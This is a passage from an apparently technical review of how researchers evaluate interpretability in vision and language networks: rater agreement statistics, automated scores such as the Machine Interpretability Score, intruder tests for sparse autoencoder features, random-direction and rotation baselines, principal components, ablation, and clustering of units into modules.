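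It also matters whether people rated the units themselves. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores statistics about a network's components, which a language model uses to answer questions such as which filters respond to dogs. Fifteen people gave 612 ratings of the system's answers, with scores above 4 out of 5. A clear, well-supported answer can deserve a 4 even if the filter it describes responds to unrelated things.

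The researchers also ran a test of the filters that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. For each of ten classes, they took images that a small network classified correctly and switched off the eight filters most closely associated with that class. Accuracy on these images fell from 100% to 61.7% on average, whereas switching off eight random filters reduced it by only 3.6 points. This result is much better evidence about the filters than the ratings are.

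Raters who use only part of a five-point scale can often agree by chance. Suppose two raters pay no attention and choose 3, 4 or 5 at random. Of the nine equally likely pairs of scores, three (33%) match exactly and seven (78%) differ by no more than one point. The average score would be 4. A report that gave only the 78% and the average would make the raters look like satisfied, consistent judges, even though their kappa would be about 0.

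Ordinary kappa is too harsh for a scale like this because it treats scores of 4 and 5 as disagreeing as much as scores of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Raters' scores can be perfectly correlated without ever agreeing, for example if Ben always scores a unit one point lower than Ann does. Correlation is therefore suitable for ranking units, but not for counting how many are meaningful. Before measuring agreement between free-text descriptions, researchers have to decide when two descriptions mean the same thing.

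### Reducing disagreement

Written criteria help most when they settle the cases on which raters are likely to differ. A rule that one theme must explain 80% of the examples leaves raters to decide whether "animal" is specific enough to count as a theme and whether weak activations matter. The annotators of the SoLU models would probably have disagreed less if their rule had excluded examples below a set activation.

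Judges can discover such gaps through calibration, in which they practise on the same few units and discuss their answers before the real work begins. They have to stop conferring once the study starts, or their verdicts will no longer be independent. Elhage and colleagues kept their verdicts independent, but they learned about the stricter standard only after unblinding the data, when it was too late to agree on a common one.

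Blinding is most useful when some of the material is a control, like the random sets of sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed with the top examples.

Calculating agreement requires at least two people to judge some of the same units, and a small overlap gives an imprecise estimate. Ann and Ben's kappa of 0.35 came from 100 units, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.54. With 20 units, the interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.8, which is too wide to be much use. Additional judges cost money that could pay for more images. In the validation study by Oikarinen and colleagues, small budgets were better spent on more images with fewer workers each, and larger budgets on more workers per image.

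Researchers can also report each judge's results separately. The overall figure of about 35% for ordinary neurons hides the fact that one annotator accepted half as many as the others did. Requiring a consensus also hides differences. Gale and colleagues required 80% of viewers to agree, so a unit that convinced three out of five viewers counted the same as one that convinced none.

### Why agreement is not correctness

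All of these measures make judges more consistent, but the judges can still agree on a wrong answer, because they usually see the same pictures and the same features may mislead them all. Gale and colleagues described a unit whose synthetic images looked like dogs to every viewer, although its average activation was highest for monitors. Adding more viewers would have made the wrong answer seem better supported.

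Workers in the validation study may also have shared mistakes. If every worker had erred on 23% of images, independently and equally often in both directions, kappa would have been at most 0.29, but it was 0.40. The workers may have missed concepts more often than they saw ones that weren't there, which could raise kappa somewhat. Or they may have tended to be wrong about the same images, perhaps because those images were ambiguous or ImageNet's labels were wrong. In that case, a majority of three would be wrong more often than the 13.4% calculated above, because voting can't correct an error that most of the workers share.

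Oikarinen and colleagues could compare their workers' answers with ImageNet's labels because they chose concepts that ImageNet already covers. No such labels exist for what a hidden unit responds to, so even when all raters agree about a unit, their judgement still needs a prediction test.

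## Replacing human judges with automated scores

A prediction test needs human participants, and paying them is expensive. Researchers spent at least $12,000, or about $16 per unit, running the forced-choice task on 767 units from nine image networks. They hoped that others could use the data to learn to predict people's results. In their own first attempts, reported in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), they could not predict people's performance well from either how concentrated a unit's activation was within an image or how rarely the unit fired.

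Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, had more success by analysing the images instead of the activations. They kept the forced-choice task but replaced the human participant with a program that compares images, and they call the result the Machine Interpretability Score.

### A forced-choice trial without a person

The program scores a unit like this:

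1. Run the ImageNet training photographs through the network. Keep the 200 that activate the unit most and the 200 that activate it least.
2. Set aside the 20 least extreme photographs in each group as query images, and use the other 180 as references. This gives 20 trials, each with one query image and nine references from each group.
3. Encode every photograph as a list of numbers with DreamSim, a similarity measure built from several image networks and adjusted to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike. The similarity of two photographs is the cosine similarity of their lists.
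4. For each query image q, take its average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtract its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call the result Δ(q).
5. Compare the two query images, q⁺ (strong) and q⁻ (weak), and turn the difference into a probability of choosing correctly.
6. Average the probabilities over the 20 trials.

The formula for step 5 is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)] / 0.16

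Suppose the strong query image has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, so Δ(q⁺) is 0.3. The weak query image has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4, so Δ(q⁻) is −0.1. Then z = 0.4 / 0.16 = 2.5, and p is about 0.92. If the two query images had the same Δ, p would be 0.5, as for someone who guesses. (The paper multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing, but no score could then exceed about 0.65, and it reports scores of 0.99.)

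The researchers fitted only the 0.16 to the human data, using 5% of the units. This fit brings the scores into the same range as people's results, so the matching range is not evidence for the method. Evidence would have to come from agreement between the scores and people's results on which units are easy or hard.

### Agreement with people

The score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80 across the units that people had already judged. Only about 30 people judged each unit, so the measured accuracy was noisy. If 80% of all possible participants would get a unit right, a sample of 30 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated this noise and estimated that the highest achievable correlation was about 0.82.

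When they averaged the scores over each network's units, the correlation rose to 0.98. That sounds more impressive, but it is weaker evidence that the score gets individual units right, as the researchers' tests of two older similarity measures show:

| Similarity measure | Correlation with people, per network | Correlation with people, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | about 0.5 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
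| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |

All three ranked the networks nearly correctly, but LPIPS was unreliable for single units. Errors on individual units largely cancel out when averaged.

The researchers also made predictions before collecting any answers. From the untested units of GoogLeNet and another network, ResNet-50, they picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then gave the usual task to 236 online workers. The workers did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between the scores and the workers' performance was 0.85, though using only the two extremes makes a high correlation more likely.

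### Scores for 70 million units

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet, where researchers did most of their inspection by eye, had the highest average, so it is an unusually favourable case. The best units scored about the same in every network, and most of the difference between networks came from their worst units. Some networks had a distinct group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5.

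Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower interpretability scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which tested people on six vision transformers, found no correlation between interpretability and performance. The relationship may therefore depend on the networks or on how researchers measure interpretability.

Within a network, scores typically fell over the first fifth of the layers, then rose steadily, and fell again in the last tenth. Wider convolutional and linear layers scored higher. The superposition hypothesis would predict this, since fewer features need to share a unit when a layer has more units, but width may also correlate with other factors, such as depth.

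The researchers also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its average score was above the chance level of 0.5 even before training began, when its units seemed to respond largely to colour. A unit can therefore score above chance without having learned anything. The average jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training photographs, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people find easy, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

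### What automation fixes and what it inherits

Automatically scoring every unit in a network took less than an hour on average on one graphics processor, whereas paying people to judge 70 million units would have cost over $1 billion. Because the program can score every unit, researchers no longer have to choose which ones to test, and readers no longer have to wonder how they chose. The score is also repeatable, since the same photographs and similarity measure always produce the same number, while human judges vary in strictness.

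But the program is given only 400 of about 1.3 million photographs, or 0.03%, so the invented bicycle unit could score close to 1, just as it could with people. Researchers can choose less extreme query images. Zimmermann and colleagues did this when they repeated their comparison of networks using images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles, although their main results come from the extremes.

The choice of similarity measure also affects which images count as sharing a theme. DreamSim compares whole photographs, so it could give a low score to a curve detector that researchers understand well. Such a unit can fire on a clock, a cup and a wheel, which share a curve and perhaps little else.

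The program cannot describe a unit, yet it reproduces people's successes and failures. This suggests that people can also match the pictures without working out what the unit responds to, which is a weakness of the task. Because the score is already close to the estimated ceiling, researchers would need more human answers to tell whether a new version was better.

### Directions that score better than units

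An earlier, simpler score leaves out weakly activating images. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, take the five photographs that activate a unit most and average the similarity of every pair, as measured by LPIPS. A unit scores high if these photographs look alike.

To check LPIPS against people, they had a program choose the query image that most resembled any one of the nine strong references, then compared its choices with those of human participants. Agreement was reasonable in the early layers of a ResNet-50, reaching 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it was poorer in later layers. They therefore limited most of their analysis to one early layer. The check supports using LPIPS in place of human judgement in those early layers, but it doesn't directly test the top-five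 average. They also ran the check on a network trained on ImageNet, whereas the network they analysed was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

They then asked whether some directions would score better than the layer's 256 units. They used K-means clustering to group images that produced similar patterns of activation, and took the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher than both the units and directions from a sparse autoencoder. In a simulated forced-choice task, the K-means directions still outperformed the units when the researchers used less extreme images, although accuracy fell for both. Adding two units together usually lowered the score, but some pairs produced a direction with a more consistent theme than either unit alone.

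Klindt and colleagues take this as support for superposition. But in their own control, directions also scored better than units in untrained networks, which weakens the case. Part of the advantage may come from the clustering itself. K-means groups images that produce similar activations in the layer, and such images will often look alike regardless of what the network has learned.

Zimmermann and colleagues found mixed results when they scored sparse autoencoder features. In a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.91, the features did not score systematically higher than the units. In a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 0.85, the features reached 0.92.

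### Testing language-model features without descriptions

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure for language models, in which one language model writes a description of each feature, a scorer tests how well the description predicts activations, and researchers combine the results into an overall score. In early versions, the scorer predicted the strength of each activation. In a later method called detection, it predicts only whether a text activates the feature at all, which helped cut the cost by a factor of about 150.

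Much of this work still relies on the strongest examples. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, randomly selects 100 features, but only from those that pass filters for activation strength and number of examples, and uses GPT-4o to describe and score them from their top-activating texts.

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) object to basing the score on a description. A low score may mean that the feature is incoherent, or only that the language model described it badly. Some features may have a pattern that people can recognise but can't put into a short phrase. They propose two tests that need no description.

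In the intruder test, a judge sees five short texts and must find the intruder, the only one that doesn't activate the feature. Activating words are highlighted in the other four texts, and random words are highlighted in the intruder so that the highlighting doesn't give it away. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, and the score averages over all ten tenths, so it covers both weak and strong activations.

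The researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time with the strongest activations. Guessing would give 20%. They then gave the same test to language models. The correlation with their own scores was 0.83 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. The researchers usually scored higher than the language models, which is some reassurance that the models were not finding patterns too obscure for people. But the human scores are rough, since each feature had only 10 to 20 trials. The two researchers also study sparse autoencoders, so they may not be typical judges.

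The other test closely follows the Machine Interpretability Score. A small model encodes texts as lists of numbers, and a program checks whether a new activating text is closer to other activating texts than to texts that don't activate the feature. The table compares the human intruder results with both tests and with two methods that do use descriptions.

| Automated method | Needs a description? | Correlation with human intruder scores |
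|---|---|---|
| Text similarity, standard encoder | No | 0.42 |
| Text similarity, specially trained encoder | No | 0.78 |
| Intruder test with a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Judging whether a highlighted word activates the feature | Yes | 0.77 |
| Judging whether a text activates the feature (detection) | Yes | 0.48 |

Dropping the description does not improve agreement by itself, since one method that uses descriptions did as well as the best methods that don't. Paulo and Belrose also had to train the text-similarity test's encoder on about 300 features that had already scored well on the two description-based methods, so the test isn't fully independent of those methods.

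They also changed the intruder test so that all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different part of its activation range. If a feature simply switched on for one kind of thing, its strong and weak examples would look alike, and a judge would pick the intruder about 20% of the time. When four texts came from the top tenth and the intruder from the bottom tenth, a language model was right 51% of the time. When four came from the bottom tenth and the intruder from the top, it was right only about 13% of the time. The 51% result rules out the idea that most of the features simply switch on for one kind of thing, and the 13% result is hard to explain if a feature tracks one thing by degree.

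### Failures that appear only in pairs

Scoring features one at a time can miss problems in how several features divide a subject. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool for finding such problems. Three interpretability researchers used it to examine 16,384 sparse autoencoder features from the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the tool shows examples from across the activation range, descriptions by three language models, and automated scores for each description. It also shows features with similar directions side by side.

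One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Another fired only on "state". Each had a coherent theme and a faithful description, so neither would have looked faulty alone. Comparing the two showed that the first feature apparently did not fire on "state". Anyone who used it to detect all words beginning with "sta" would miss a common one, and would see no sign of this in the feature's own examples.

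Kim and colleagues then compared the experts with a rule that used only automated measures and fixed thresholds. They judged both against labels for 233 features, which one of the researchers had assigned after consulting a language model's reasoning. Of the features with no coherent pattern, the rule correctly identified only 10% and accepted 58% as well explained, while the experts correctly identified 67% to 87%. But the rule caught 77% of the arbitrarily split features, compared with 23% to 44% for the experts, because it compared features with each other and flagged those with similar directions. A program can therefore look for suspicious pairs too, although a person may still have to decide whether the boundary between two features makes sense.

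Overall, each expert did only slightly better than the rule, with an average F1-score across the categories of 0.37 to 0.41, compared with 0.36 for the rule. In about two hours, each expert could label only a small part of the collection by hand, and a classifier extended those labels to the rest. Most of the experts' errors came from the classifier's labels, which scored 0.23 to 0.29, while the hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. Pooling all three experts' work raised the overall score to 0.62, but this figure would not hold for the whole collection, because every feature in the reference set had been labelled by hand by at least one expert.

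The automated descriptions could also mislead the experts. One expert read the descriptions before the examples and later had to reverse three verdicts. The two who looked at the examples first did not have this problem.

### Training a network to raise its score

A score that takes almost no compute could become a training target. Zimmermann and colleagues hope for a version that training can optimise directly, but they also warn that people might build networks that score very well while their workings remain obscure. Someone could then trust such a network more than they should.

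The correlation of 0.80 comes from networks that nobody had trained to score well. Picking out high-scoring units in existing networks is fairly safe, and the 236 workers confirmed that people find such units easy. Training is different, because it can change the relationship between the score and what people understand. It could raise the score in several ways without making the network any easier to understand:

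- It could tidy up the few hundred photographs at each end of a unit's range and leave the middle as mixed as before. The SoLU models may have done something like this when they kept unrelated properties at low strength.
- It could favour simple units, such as colour detectors. The ResNet-50 had its highest average score after one pass through the training data, when it was still a poor classifier.
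- It could produce many copies of one easy unit, since nothing in the average penalises duplicates. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes a separate measure of redundancy, which could expose this.
- It could stop difficult units from responding to anything. The researchers leave out units whose activation never changes, so switching off the worst units would raise the average.
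- It could find groups of photographs that DreamSim rates as similar but people don't.

Requiring the network to stay accurate would rule out the crudest of these, such as a network made up entirely of colour detectors. Training could still move the confusing part of a unit's behaviour to inputs the score doesn't cover. To detect this, researchers would need tests not used in training, such as a different similarity measure, examples from the middle of the activation range, and a new group of people.

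## From single units to directions and modules

A high score is evidence about one unit. Researchers often want to draw the larger conclusion that the network is made up of such units, with a later layer building a car detector, for example, from parts such as a window detector and a wheel detector. A coherent unit supports this conclusion only if other ways of dividing up the layer would look less coherent and the network uses the unit.

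### Random directions as a baseline

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared units with random directions. They wrote a layer's activations for an image x as a list, φ(x), and looked for the images with the highest value of

φ(x) · v

which is the activation of the direction v. They did this first for single units and then for directions with random weights. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction of length 1 typically gives each unit a weight of about 1/16, so no single unit dominates it.

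In a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the images that most activated one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s with a rounded lower stroke. The images that most activated one random direction were 2s with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for units and for random directions looked similarly coherent. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that units are no better than random directions for finding out what a layer represents, and that the meaning seems to lie in the whole space of activations.

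The evidence is a few rows of pictures. The researchers used no independent raters and did not count how many directions failed to look coherent. The MNIST figure shows four random directions. Even if only 70% of random directions looked coherent, all four would look coherent about a quarter of the time.

In blinded counts on BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did, so coherent top ten examples were no evidence that a neuron was special. This result may depend on the network, since *Feature Visualization* found that random directions in GoogLeNet were interpretable less often than units.

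### Rotating a layer

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested the same idea with a measure that covers a whole dataset. They used a collection of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours to scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. The method works like this:

1. For each unit, find the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
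2. Mark the regions of each image where the unit exceeds it.
3. Compare the marked regions with the labelled regions for every concept, using intersection over union (the area in both, divided by the area in either).
4. Call the unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the result is above 0.04.
5. Count the different concepts that have at least one detector.

The intersection over union threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If a concept covers 1% of the total area and a unit marks 0.5%, the unit passes when only about 12% of its marked area shows the concept. Marking regions at random would score about 0.003, so a unit that passes is well above chance, but most of the area it marks could still lack the concept. The researchers say that changing the threshold alters the number of detectors but not how networks compare.

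They then rotated the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Rotation replaces the layer's 256 units with 256 new directions, all at right angles to one another. Suppose a layer has just two units, one for snow and one for buses. A snowy picture gives them activations of 4 and 0, and a picture of a bus gives 0 and 4. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees produces

r₁ = (a₁ + a₂) / √2 and r₂ = (a₂ − a₁) / √2

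Both pictures now give r₁ a value of about 2.8, so it no longer distinguishes snow from buses. But r₁ and r₂ together still contain all the original information, because a₁ = (r₁ − r₂) / √2 and a₂ = (r₁ + r₂) / √2. If the next stage of the network first undoes the rotation, the network's outputs don't change.

The rotated layer detected 80% fewer concepts than the original, and the number of detectors fell steadily as the rotation grew. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions, the rotated layer would have detected different concepts but roughly as many.

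*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, repeats the full rotation ten times on each of two more AlexNets. The number of detectors dropped in both, and more so in the scene network, which had more to begin with. To check whether a network could learn from a rotated layer, the researchers retrained the layers above it and reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained without the rotation.

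The longer paper also helps to explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. After rotation, the best direction for detecting heads had top images that looked highly consistent, but it matched heads less well over the whole dataset than the original unit did. Anyone judging by top images alone would have found the two equally good.

The rotation test is good evidence that this layer's units line up with nameable concepts more often than random directions do. Each unit passes through its own nonlinear step during training, so training plausibly gives individual units a special status. But the rotated version works just as well, so the network does not depend on this alignment. The count also misses any coherent pattern that nobody has labelled. Random directions are a weak baseline, and comparing units with well-chosen directions would better test whether units are the natural parts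 of a network.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis is one way to choose directions. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most over a set of inputs. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying at right angles to the earlier ones.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared these components with the units of AlexNet. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance in activations. It took the 2,782 highest-variance units, out of 4,096, to account for the same share.

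Principal components capture the most variance possible for any given number of perpendicular directions, so units could at best have matched them in this comparison. The size of the gap still shows that the units' activations largely rise and fall together, so describing the units one by one would mean describing much of the same variation repeatedly.

Dey and colleagues also tested whether people could make sense of the components. They showed images for a series of points along a direction, from its lowest values to its highest. Each of 22 participants saw this series beside a shuffled copy and had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right. Participants did better on average with components than with units in every layer, most clearly in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected ones.

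This task covers a direction's whole range, which the top ten examples do not. But it may favour directions with high variance, whatever they represent. To illustrate each point along a direction, the researchers looked for the image patches whose activations across the whole layer were closest to it. Moving along one unit's axis changes only one activation out of thousands, so the nearest patches may hardly change, and a shuffled series would then look much like the original. Moving along the first principal component changes many activations at once, so participants may have found the components easier partly because there was more change to see.

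Ablation results are similarly hard to interpret. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance units. But a component usually carries much more variance than a unit, so removing it changes the layer more. Removing equal amounts of variance would be a fairer test of whether components or units matter more.

Dey and colleagues conclude that methods for explaining networks like AlexNet should avoid using neurons. This is compatible with the rotation test on another AlexNet, because a unit can match nameable concepts better than a random direction does and still be a poor summary of how the layer's activations vary.

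Principal components may not be the natural parts either. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built an artificial layer of 28 edge filters that differed in three known ways: the orientation of the edges, how closely spaced they were, and whether dark or light came first. Principal components revealed the spacing and the order of dark and light, but not the orientation. Independent component analysis, which doesn't require the directions to be at right angles, revealed all three. The researchers suspect that principal components missed the orientation because of this requirement. They also warn that judging such pictures is subjective, and that people more readily notice the changes they expect.

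Klindt and colleagues found a third set of directions by clustering, and these also scored higher than single units. Each method selects the directions that do best by its own criterion, so finding good directions does not show which ones the network uses.

A network's parts may not be directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same positive number keeps their direction but can switch some later units on or off. A direction may therefore affect the network differently depending on how strongly it is active.

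### Structure that comes from the data

An untrained network is a useful control because it has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features received automated interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models.

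A network with random weights still tends to give similar activations to similar inputs, and text is full of repetition. The word "Tuesday" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, so a sparse autoencoder can find a direction that picks it out. A language model can then describe the feature accurately and predict when it will fire, even though the structure it describes came from the text rather than from training.

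A trained model and an untrained one can get similar scores even if their features differ. The trained model might have a feature for sarcasm where the untrained one has a feature for a single word, and both could score well, because the score measures only how well the description fits. But a researcher who reports a high average score without testing an untrained copy can't claim that training produced the high score.

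Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a more general argument in the 2025 essay *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. The essay distinguishes features of the activations, which help to describe the patterns in a layer's activations, from features of the model, which the network uses in its calculations. Activations are transformed inputs, so they carry over many patterns from the data, including patterns that the rest of the network does not use. Someone who studies only one layer's activations cannot tell which patterns the network uses.

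Suppose a network processes blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. The network then has four features (blue, red, square and circle), and every object activates two of them. A sparse autoencoder with four components will instead learn one component for each kind of object, because its training rewards having few components active at once, and this way only one is active at a time. Each component will have a coherent set of top examples, such as ten blue squares, even though no later part of the network uses "blue square" as a unit of information.

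In another example, a layer of ten units helps calculate x². Each unit outputs a simple bent line, and the next layer adds the ten outputs with fixed weights to approximate the curve. Only the direction given by those weights affects the answer, but nothing about the activations distinguishes it from other directions in the ten-dimensional space. One reader tried the example and found that the second principal component came fairly close to x², but didn't think it was a helpful account of the network. Another pointed out that the direction is easy to find from gradients, since they measure how the output responds to a change in each unit.

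The essay's examples are small and invented, so they show that this kind of mistake can happen, but not how common it is. A commenter accepted the criticisms but thought they didn't justify the title, because a layer's activations contain everything the network needs for its answer and are a good place to start. The essay recommends using information from several layers, gradients or the weights to learn how the network uses the activations. The work on curve detectors meets this standard better than most, because it examined the weights as well as the activations.

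### Whether selective units matter more

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) used ablation to test whether units that fire mostly for one class matter more to a network than units with no obvious preference. On the whole they did not, and a unit's class selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network's accuracy fell without it.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), by Zhou, Bau and others, examines which characteristics of a unit predict its contribution. It confirms that selectivity is a poor predictor of how removing a unit affects overall accuracy. But it finds that removing a single unit can sharply reduce accuracy on particular classes, and that selectivity helps predict these losses.

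The two findings are compatible, because one class contributes very little to overall accuracy. If a network sorts pictures into 365 equally common kinds of scene, removing a unit that only one scene depends on can reduce overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points. By that measure, a unit that raises accuracy on every scene by half a percentage point would look more important. The ski-resort experiment by Bau and colleagues showed the same contrast between accuracy on one scene and accuracy on all scenes.

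The right measure depends on the claim. If the claim is that a snow unit has a specific function, the relevant measure is accuracy on scenes that involve snow. Overall accuracy is the right measure for the different claim that the network's general accuracy depends on selective units.

Bau and colleagues conclude that units reveal how a classifier breaks down each scene into visual concepts. Ablation supports this better than top images do, but they removed only units, so the experiment can't show that units are better parts than other directions would be. A lack of effect is also ambiguous, because if several units do the same job, switching off one would change little even though the network normally uses it.

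Selectivity scores can also fail to distinguish between highly selective units, which are the ones researchers most want to compare. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, examined ten such units in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. All ten scored almost exactly 1.00, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002. Bocini therefore measured each unit's effect separately, by setting its activation to zero, then to double its normal value, and recording how much the 640 numbers that CLIP uses to represent an image changed. This tests whether the unit affects the rest of the network, but not whether the effect fits the unit's description.

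Changing the input is another way to test a description. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes units with combinations of concepts, then uses the descriptions to choose words or image patches that should activate particular units. Inserting these into an input changed the network's answers in predictable ways. A correct prediction is stronger evidence for a description than a coherent set of top activating examples, though a pasted patch will also affect many other units.

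### Units that work together

A network could also have parts larger than a unit. A module would be a group of units that together do a describable job, as a car's fuel pump and injectors are separate components of one system.

Some networks are designed with separate branches. AlexNet's early layers split into two, originally so that the network could run on two processors. After training, one branch mainly contained units for black-and-white edges, and the other mainly contained units for colour. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes this and similar cases. In InceptionV1, whose layers also have parallel branches, the researchers found that related units tended to be in the same branch. They argued that this specialisation arises consistently and may reflect an organisation that networks have even without branches.

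Branches are a promising place to look for structure because their boundaries exist before anyone inspects the units, so a researcher can't move them afterwards to make the groups look tidier. But people sorted the units into families largely from visualisations, so the evidence about which families share a branch is only as reliable as their judgements.

Most networks have no such boundaries within a layer, so researchers have to find the groups themselves. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, developed a way to do this without anyone looking at a picture:

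1. Treat the network as a graph in which every unit is a node.
2. Connect the units in one of two ways. Either use the size of the weights between them, or use how closely their activations are correlated over a set of images.
3. Divide the graph into clusters whose members have strong connections with one another. Do this once for the whole network and once for each layer separately.
4. Where a cluster spans several layers, split it by layer.
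5. For each resulting group, pick 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.
6. Test whether the real group scores higher than the random ones.

Matching the size and layer matters because removing 50 units will usually do more damage than removing five, and some layers are easier to damage than others.

Hod and colleagues used four measures. For the first two, they switched off a group of units and measured the loss of overall accuracy and how unevenly that loss fell across classes. The other two used feature visualisation. The researchers optimised an image to activate the whole group and recorded the strength of the activation, which they called the visualisation score. If one image can strongly excite every unit in a group, the units probably respond to related things. They also fed the image back through the network and measured how spread out the output was over the possible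 classes.

To compare a real group's result x with the average μ of its random groups, they calculated

effect = 2x / (x + μ)

This is 1 if there is no difference, and an effect of 1.05 means that the real group's result is about 10% higher. The average effects for VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, were:

| How the units were grouped | Visualisation score | Accuracy lost | Unevenness of loss across classes |
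|---|---|---|---|
| By weights, whole network | 1.04 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| By weights, layer by layer | 1.08 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| By activations, whole network | 1.07 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| By activations, layer by layer | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.88 |

The visualisation effects correspond to scores 9% to 16% higher than those of random groups. The real groups also mattered more to the network's accuracy. But they don't seem to be specific to particular classes, such as dogs or buses. Removing a real group spread the damage more evenly over the classes than removing a random group did, and the network's outputs for the optimised images were no more concentrated on a few classes than they were for random groups. The units in a group could still all respond to something more basic that many classes have in common, such as fur or straight edges.

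### How much the grouping builds in

Grouping units by correlated activations partly guarantees a high visualisation score. If two units fire on the same photographs, the method tends to group them, and those photographs are already images that excite both. Hod and colleagues also squared the correlations, so units that move in opposite directions count as related, just as the visualisation score ignores the sign of each activation.

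Grouping units by their weights uses no images or activations, so strongly connected units could have turned out to respond to unrelated things. Two units that draw on the same earlier units will often respond to similar inputs, but that similarity reflects how the network calculates, which is what the researchers wanted to find out.

In a smaller VGG-type network trained on CIFAR-10, groups based on activations had visualisation effects of 1.33 and 1.38, larger than VGG-16's. Groups based on weights had effects of 0.87 and 1.01, about the same as random groups or worse. In VGG-16, both kinds of grouping gave similar results, so the small effects of 1.04 and 1.08 for its weight-based groups are better evidence of structure than the much larger effects for activation-based groups in the CIFAR-10 network.

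Even grouping by weights can pick out duplicates, because units with nearly the same weights will probably end up in one group and respond to the same image. A set of duplicates isn't much of a module. Hod and colleagues argue that duplicates don't explain everything, partly because activation-based groups, which should contain more duplicates, did not reliably beat weight-based groups. This holds for VGG-16 but not for the visualisation scores in the CIFAR-10 network.

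Their other reason comes from networks trained without two common techniques that encourage duplication. Groups in these networks often had larger effects. However, the paper prints the same figures and standard errors for the ablation and visualisation tests on these networks. This looks like a copying error, so it is unclear which test the figures come from.

Averages can also hide a few unusual groups, so the researchers calculated a second statistic. They ranked each real group among its 19 random ones and converted the rank to a number p between 0 and 1, with lower values for higher scores. They then averaged −log p over all the real groups. A group that scores higher than all 19 has a p of 0.025 and a −log p of about 3.7, while a group in the middle has a −log p of about 0.7. If real groups were no different from random ones, the average would be 0.98.

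In VGG-16, the statistic was between 1.72 and 1.90 for the visualisation scores and between 1.66 and 2.54 for accuracy lost. In ResNet18, another ImageNet network, the statistic for accuracy lost was 1.29 to 1.42, although the average effect was slightly below 1. The clustering therefore found more exceptionally important groups than chance would, but the typical group was no more important than a random one. With 19 controls, though, one group in 20 will beat them all by luck, so the method can show that a network contains unusual groups without proving that any particular group is one of them.

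Hod and colleagues also tried the clustering on a task with a known division. They placed two handwritten digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum. Almost all the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups did so less. This is a useful check that the method can find a division when the task has one. Nobody knows what the groups in VGG-16 do, and the method isn't designed to find out. The researchers recommend it for choosing which groups to study more closely.

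### What a claim about structure needs

A claim about how a network is organised needs a baseline, a sample that nobody chose for its looks, and an intervention. The right baseline depends on the claim:

| Claim | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
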